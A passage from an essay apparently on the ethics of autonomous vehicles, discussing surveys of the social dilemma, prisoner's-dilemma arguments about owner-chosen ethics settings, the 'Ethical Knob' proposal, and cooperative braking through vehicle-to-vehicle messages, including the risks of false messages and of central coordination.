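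| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car (up to 100)? | Median of 19 for one that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying it |
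| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices (up to 100)? | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car (up to 100)? | Median of 21 if the law requires it to minimise deaths, 59 if not |

In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as fairly moral, at about 60 out of 100, but few wanted to buy a car that would make it. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. The usual remedy is regulation, but participants disliked that too. A law requiring cars to minimise deaths might therefore cause more deaths, if it led people to delay buying a safer technology.

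These results are weak evidence about real purchases. Participants earned 25 cents each on Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs whose users do not necessarily represent the American public. Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car by 2015, and even the self-protective model scored only 50, so some of the reluctance was probably about the technology itself. Today many passengers hail a driverless taxi instead of buying a car. They do not choose its software, although the taxi company has a commercial reason to favour its passengers.

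Later evidence is mixed. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves. But Krügel, at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, found people more generous when asked about risks instead of certain deaths. In a representative German survey with interactive pictures of traffic, participants accepted some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The survey measured which manoeuvres people preferred, not which car they would buy, so it does not replicate the American surveys. It does suggest that the dilemma is milder in ordinary driving.

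### A prisoner's dilemma of settings

In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that letting owners choose their cars' ethics settings would make them all less safe. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both choose selfishly than if they cooperate.

Suppose Alice and Bob each own a self-driving car. The table gives invented risks of death per million trips.

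| | Bob's car minimises total harm | Bob's car protects its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's car minimises total harm** | Alice 2, Bob 2 | Alice 5, Bob 1 |
| **Alice's car protects its occupants** | Alice 1, Bob 5 | Alice 4, Bob 4 |

If Bob's car minimises total harm, Alice can reduce her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing the selfish setting. If Bob's car protects him, the same choice reduces her risk from 5 to 4. She therefore chooses the selfish setting either way, and so does Bob. Each then faces a risk of 4, although each would face a risk of only 2 if both cars minimised total harm.

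People sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma when they meet repeatedly, because they can stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. This is difficult on the road, because Alice rarely meets the same driver twice and cannot see another car's settings.

In Gogoll and Müller's example, one car carries two people, another carries one, and a dilemma arises in which one car must be sacrificed. If both cars are programmed to protect their own occupants, and each is equally likely to be the one that can choose, either one or two people die, or 1.5 on average. If both are programmed to minimise harm, one person always dies. Somebody who did not know which seat they would occupy would have a one-in-two chance of dying in the first case and a one-in-three chance in the second.

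The example also shows that cars that minimise deaths favour full cars. Owners could make themselves safer by carrying passengers. Gogoll and Müller consider whether people might even pay for company, but think this highly unlikely to matter.

### Whether one car's setting endangers others

The argument depends on owners being selfish and on a selfish setting harming others more than it helps its owner. In the invented figures, Alice's selfish setting always lowers her own risk by 1 and raises Bob's by 3. If it raised Bob's by only 0.5, and his had the same effect on her, two selfish cars would give each owner a risk of 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is better than the 2 each would face if neither car were selfish. There would be no dilemma, and both owners could choose the selfish setting.

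In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner caused less harm than the combined one to its own car and to other vehicles, but more to pedestrians and cyclists. Based on these results, two motorists would have no reason to agree not to use selfish settings, because each would benefit from the other's selfish setting.

Tolksdorf and colleagues found that their egoistic setting slightly lowered the car's own risk but raised the risk to other road users, which is closer to Gogoll and Müller's premise. They report the two changes as percentages of different starting points, so it is unclear which is larger in absolute terms. Both studies changed only one car's setting, so neither shows what would happen if thousands of owners chose the egoistic setting.

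The prisoner's dilemma fits less well once pedestrians are included, because Alice and Bob can threaten each other with selfish settings but a pedestrian has no setting to change. Pedestrians also strengthen the case for regulation. If motorists gain safety at pedestrians' expense, that is a reason for the law to limit motorists' choice of settings, even when motorists are content with the result.

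The argument also assumes that owners care only about their own risk. With the invented figures, switching lowers Alice's risk by 1 and raises Bob's by 3, so she has no reason to switch if she gives his risk more than a third of the weight she gives her own. Krügel's participants may well have cared that much about strangers, at least when answering a survey.

### Compulsory settings and no settings

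Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to have the same setting, which they summarise as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They think a voluntary industry standard would be hard to agree on, partly because carmakers around the world would have to adopt something their customers do not want.

Whether such a law saves lives depends on how many people it puts off. Suppose human drivers face a risk of 10 per million trips, compared with 4 in selfish automated cars and 2 in cars that minimise harm. If a share s of trips goes back to human drivers because of the law, the average risk is:

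2(1 − s) + 10s = 2 + 8s

This is below 4 only if s is less than 25%. The calculation ignores the extra danger that human drivers pose to everyone else, and including it would make the law look worse. We cannot infer s from the difference between 59 and 21 in the sixth American survey, because those numbers are ratings, not shares of buyers.

Bracanović rejects both personal and compulsory settings. In his view, a personal setting will usually be selfish and will treat other people merely as means to the owner's survival. A compulsory one takes a moral decision away from individuals and lets the state use some people as means to save others. He adds that even utilitarians should worry about the side effects of a compulsory setting, which he compares to John Harris's imaginary "survival lottery". In that lottery, a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs.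 Each death would save at least two patients, but everybody would live in fear of being picked.

The comparison is only partly convincing, because the lottery kills people who were in no danger, while many of the people in a crash are already in danger. The comparison fits better when the car steers onto a pavement. Whether the public would be afraid of such cars is an empirical question, and a setting that matters once in many millions of trips may not frighten people much.

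Bracanović proposes instead that there be no rule letting a car choose one life over another. The planner still has to send a command, so in practice this would probably resemble braking in lane. A law requiring this default in every car would end the dilemma between owners, because nobody could choose a selfish setting. A milder law could leave owners some choice but forbid any setting that adds more risk for others than it removes for the occupants. Alice's selfish setting would then be illegal, because it removes 1 for the occupants and adds 3 for others.

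### The Ethical Knob

Some legal scholars would leave the choice to the people in the car. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control with three settings. The altruistic setting puts other people's lives first, the egoistic setting puts the passengers' lives first, and the impartial setting counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. A passenger could change the setting for each trip, for example when a child is on board.

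Their main argument is legal. They compare a human driver, a program that the manufacturer fixes in advance, and a car with the knob.

| The car can stay on course or swerve | Human driver who stays on course | Manufacturer who programs the car to stay on course | Car with the knob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians ahead, one passer-by to the side | Justified, because the driver lets people die but does not actively kill | Doubtful | The setting has no effect, and the car hits the passer-by |
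| One pedestrian ahead, swerving kills the passenger | Necessity applies | Depends on the country | Follows the setting, and necessity may protect the passenger |
| Several pedestrians ahead, swerving kills the passenger | Necessity applies | Not justified | Follows the setting, and necessity may protect the passenger |

Contissa and colleagues think that the necessity defence could apply to passengers who choose the egoistic setting, as it does to drivers. They reason that these passengers' own lives are at stake, unlike the programmer's, and that the passengers have foreseen this. The passengers could still have to pay compensation.

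It is doubtful that the necessity defence covers a passenger who turns a knob before setting off. Contissa and colleagues say necessity usually requires a present danger, and that passenger is in no more danger than a programmer. English law is stricter still, as the conviction of the *Mignonette* sailors shows.

The knob also has no effect in the hardest version of the standard case, where the brakes fail and the car must hit either three pedestrians or an uninvolved person on the pavement. The passenger is safe either way. Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths, which means steering at the person on the pavement. Someone other than the passenger has made that decision, and the manufacturer still has to defend it.

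### How far a passenger may turn the knob

Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with a continuous range of settings, because the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain. The knob gives the passenger's life a weight x between 0 and 1, and each other person's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and chooses the action with the lower result.

Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, while staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. At x = 0.6, the passenger counts 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian:

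swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

staying on course: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70%, staying on course would score 0.28, so the car would hit the pedestrian. An impartial setting would still make it swerve.

The same method applies to the variant with the parked car, where steering gives the occupant a 1% chance of dying and braking gives three pedestrians a 5% chance each. The car brakes only if 0.01x is greater than 0.15(1 − x), that is, only if the occupant counts more than 15 times as much as each pedestrian. A moderately selfish passenger would therefore still choose to steer.

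An extreme setting is much harder to defend. In one of Contissa and colleagues' examples, a passenger values their own life 99 times as much as anyone else's, so the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger. They doubt that the necessity defence could cover this, and want legislation or the courts to decide how selfish a setting may be. If the knob allowed an illegal choice, they think the manufacturer would be liable as well as the passenger, so the knob moves less responsibility away from manufacturers than it first appears to.

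They also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. A premium that reflected the extra risk to others could help with the prisoner's dilemma by making selfish settings expensive. Those settings would still be unfair, because rich passengers could afford to put pedestrians at risk, and compensation is of little use to someone who has died.

### Braking together in a line of cars

Cars can also cooperate directly by radio, through vehicle-to-vehicle communication. A car might report its position, speed and how hard it can brake, typically about ten times a second, and other cars can use this information to plan a joint response.

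Take three cars of equal mass in one lane. The rear car is about to be 10 m/s faster than the front car, and the middle car can choose a speed in between. If the middle car matches the front car's speed, the rear car hits it at 10 m/s. If it goes 5 m/s faster than the front car, there are two impacts at 5 m/s. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a simple measure of the total harm is:

one impact: 10² = 100

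two impacts: 5² + 5² = 50

Sharing the difference equally halves the total. The example ignores how the first impact changes the speeds in the second, so the real saving would differ.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2015), at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of California, Berkeley, turned this idea into a controller for a whole line of cars. At each time step, it calculates how hard each car should brake to minimise the total energy of possible impacts between neighbouring cars. In simulations, it did better than direct braking, a model of human reactions and another standard controller, both in a typical emergency and across a large number of randomly varied ones. This is encouraging, but the tests measured success by impact energy, which gives an advantage to a controller designed to minimise it.

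If every car in a line brakes as hard as it can, they can still collide, because a car with good brakes may stop more quickly than the one behind it. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2024), in *Assessing the safety benefits of CACC+ based coordination*, simulated a lead car and ten followers at 90 km/h, with brakes of randomly varying strength. When every car braked fully, all 2,000 runs ended in a crash, with about six collisions each.

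Ma and colleagues then let each car adjust its braking to keep its distance. Cars collided less often when they received data from several vehicles ahead than from only one, but the remaining collisions were sometimes faster, particularly when the lead car braked very hard. This may be partly because the model stops cars instantly when they collide, so the next car hits a stationary obstacle. The extra data also let cars drive closer together with about the same safety, and a road operator might prefer to use the data for this, to fit in more traffic.

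Newer work gives the middle car more freedom. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, at Lund University in Sweden, simulated three cars in which the first and last brake fully. The middle car learns by trial and error how hard to brake at each moment. When a car i and the car behind it, i + 1, collide with a speed difference of ṽ, the harm to car i is:

H_i = m_{i+1} / (m_i + m_{i+1}) × ṽ²

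Here m is a car's mass, and the same formula with the masses swapped gives the harm to the other car. The middle car tries to minimise the sum of the harm over all impacts, with a small penalty for jerky braking. The Lund team combined the learned program with an older method that calculates the best constant braking force. The combination caused less total harm than the older method, avoided some crashes, and was more reliable than the learned program alone.

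The two harms in this formula always add up to ṽ². The masses affect only how the cars share the harm, so the total is the same whether a lorry hits a small car or another lorry. The formula also ignores how many people are in each car. Minimising "total harm" in this sense is therefore not the same as minimising injuries.

### Whether a car may accept harm to its own occupant

The Lund formula shows who bears the harm when cars share an impact. If the middle car in the example took a third option and escaped onto an empty hard shoulder, the rear car would hit the front one at 10 m/s.

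| What the middle car does | Harm to front car | Harm to middle car | Harm to rear car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the front car's speed | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Shares the difference | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Escapes onto the hard shoulder | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

If the middle car cannot escape, sharing the difference reduces its own occupant's harm from 50 to 25 but harms the occupant of the front car, which would otherwise not have been hit. If the middle car can escape, sharing means that it stays in danger as a buffer for the other two.

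Keeling's restricted Pareto principle does not settle either choice, because every option leaves somebody worse off. Under Coca-Vila's test, the danger stays with the person it would strike anyway, unless shifting it to someone else would cause far less harm. The test might allow a light bump to the front car. It does not clearly require the middle car to stay when it can escape safely, since its occupant did not cause the danger.

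A better argument for sharing is that a car in the middle on one trip may be at the front or rear on another, so a rule that halves the harm could benefit everyone over many trips. Even so, the rule does not treat everyone equally. Under the Lund formula, a 1,000 kg car that collides with a 10,000 kg lorry bears about 91% of the harm, so a small car used as a buffer would protect others much better than its owner.

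Sharing the harm between cars seems acceptable when every car involved is already in danger and the impacts are mild enough that serious injury is unlikely. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), most people wearing seat belts would suffer minor injuries at worst. But if a car could escape, and staying in the way might badly hurt its occupant, the manufacturer should not make it stay unless the occupant has volunteered, for example through an altruistic knob.

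### Warnings, delays and false messages

Messages between cars probably save more people by preventing crashes than by distributing the harm from them. *LAST-V2X* (2026) simulated three cars in a line. The first braked hard while out of radio range of the third, and the second blocked the third's view. When the second car passed on the warning, the third gained 2.0 seconds and avoided a collision in all ten runs. In the standard case, the self-driving car travels 39 m in two seconds at 70 km/h. If an oncoming car had seen the pedestrians step out two seconds earlier and sent a warning, the self-driving car could have stopped.

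*CoSel* (2026) tested cars that share what they detect and where they plan to go. In simulation, 21 of 175 cars collided with another vehicle when they received no messages from other cars, compared with 8 when they did. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 collisions per 100 cars. In a separate set of deliberately difficult scenarios, 13 of the 17 remaining collisions were with pedestrians, who do not broadcast their plans.

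Messages between cars are less useful when they arrive late, because a car at 90 km/h travels 12.5 m in half a second. The Lund simulations include delays but assume that the middle car has the data it needs before it starts to brake. Ma and colleagues left delays and lost messages to future work. A real car would need a safe response for when the data do not arrive, such as braking using only its own sensors.

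False messages bring back the problem of selfish owners. Suppose the rear car reports weaker brakes than it has. The middle car brakes more gently to leave it room and runs into the front car, although the rear car could have stopped in time. The false report makes the rear car safer but harms the other two. A digital signature can prove which car sent a message, but not that the message is true.

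A sensible precaution would be to require more evidence for more dangerous actions. An unconfirmed warning could justify slowing down a little, because a false alarm would delay the car by only a few seconds. But the car should not hit anybody based on a message that its own sensors cannot confirm. This would reduce the benefit of coordinated braking, but it would also remove much of the reason to send false messages.

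### Cars with human drivers behind them

Coordination is harder when some cars have human drivers, who react later and send no messages. In *Longitudinal Safety Analysis For Heterogeneous Platoon Of Automated And Human Vehicles*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2018) simulated a line of 11 cars at 100 to 110 km/h and varied the share of connected cars among the ten following cars. In the simulation, human drivers took about 1.1 seconds to react.

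When the connected cars simply braked as hard as possible, replacing 10% of the human drivers with them made crashes more frequent and more severe, probably because a connected car stops almost at once and the human driver behind it cannot. Crashes became rarer again as the share of connected cars grew.

A central controller that minimised impact energy could in theory prevent every crash when all the cars were connected. When fewer than about 80% were connected, a simpler rule did better. Each connected car braked enough to match its neighbour's speed before the gap became unsafe, and the crash rate fell from 0.44 with only human drivers to 0.02 with only connected cars. Central control also moved crashes towards the front of the line when half or more of the followers were connected. So while human drivers are common, keeping a safe distance may be more useful than complex cooperation,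 and it raises fewer questions about who gets hit.

### Central coordination by a public authority

Santoni de Sio suggested going further than common rules for manufacturers by having a public agency oversee an automated system that monitors traffic and manages emergencies directly, according to the law. This would solve the cooperation problem between owners, because nobody could choose a selfish setting. The system could also detect more than any one car, and a court would have a single set of rules to examine.

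Parts of this idea already exist in simulation. In *A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025), cars and roadside equipment jointly set the order in which vehicles cross a junction without traffic lights. The system simplifies the negotiation by first grouping the cars that affect each other most, and in simulations traffic passed more safely and efficiently. *A Collision-Aware Predictive Rerouting Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a controller that sends connected cars around crash areas. When it needs to avoid a crash, it excludes any route through the affected roads, however fast.

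These systems work before an emergency, when there is time to exchange messages. In the standard case, the car reaches the pedestrians in about a second. A distant computer would have to receive the data, choose a manoeuvre and send it back within a fraction of that time, and the car would need its own plan in case the connection failed.

The legal problem is more serious in Germany, because the aircraft ruling would apply more directly to a public agency than to a private manufacturer. The German Ethics Commission also warned that complete central control of traffic is ethically questionable unless total surveillance and manipulation of the vehicles can be ruled out. One successful attack on such a system could affect every connected car.

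An authority could avoid most of these difficulties by coordinating speeds, routes and right of way, and leaving last-second decisions to the car. In the standard case, a temporary limit of 50 km/h on a crowded street would have let the car stop in time.
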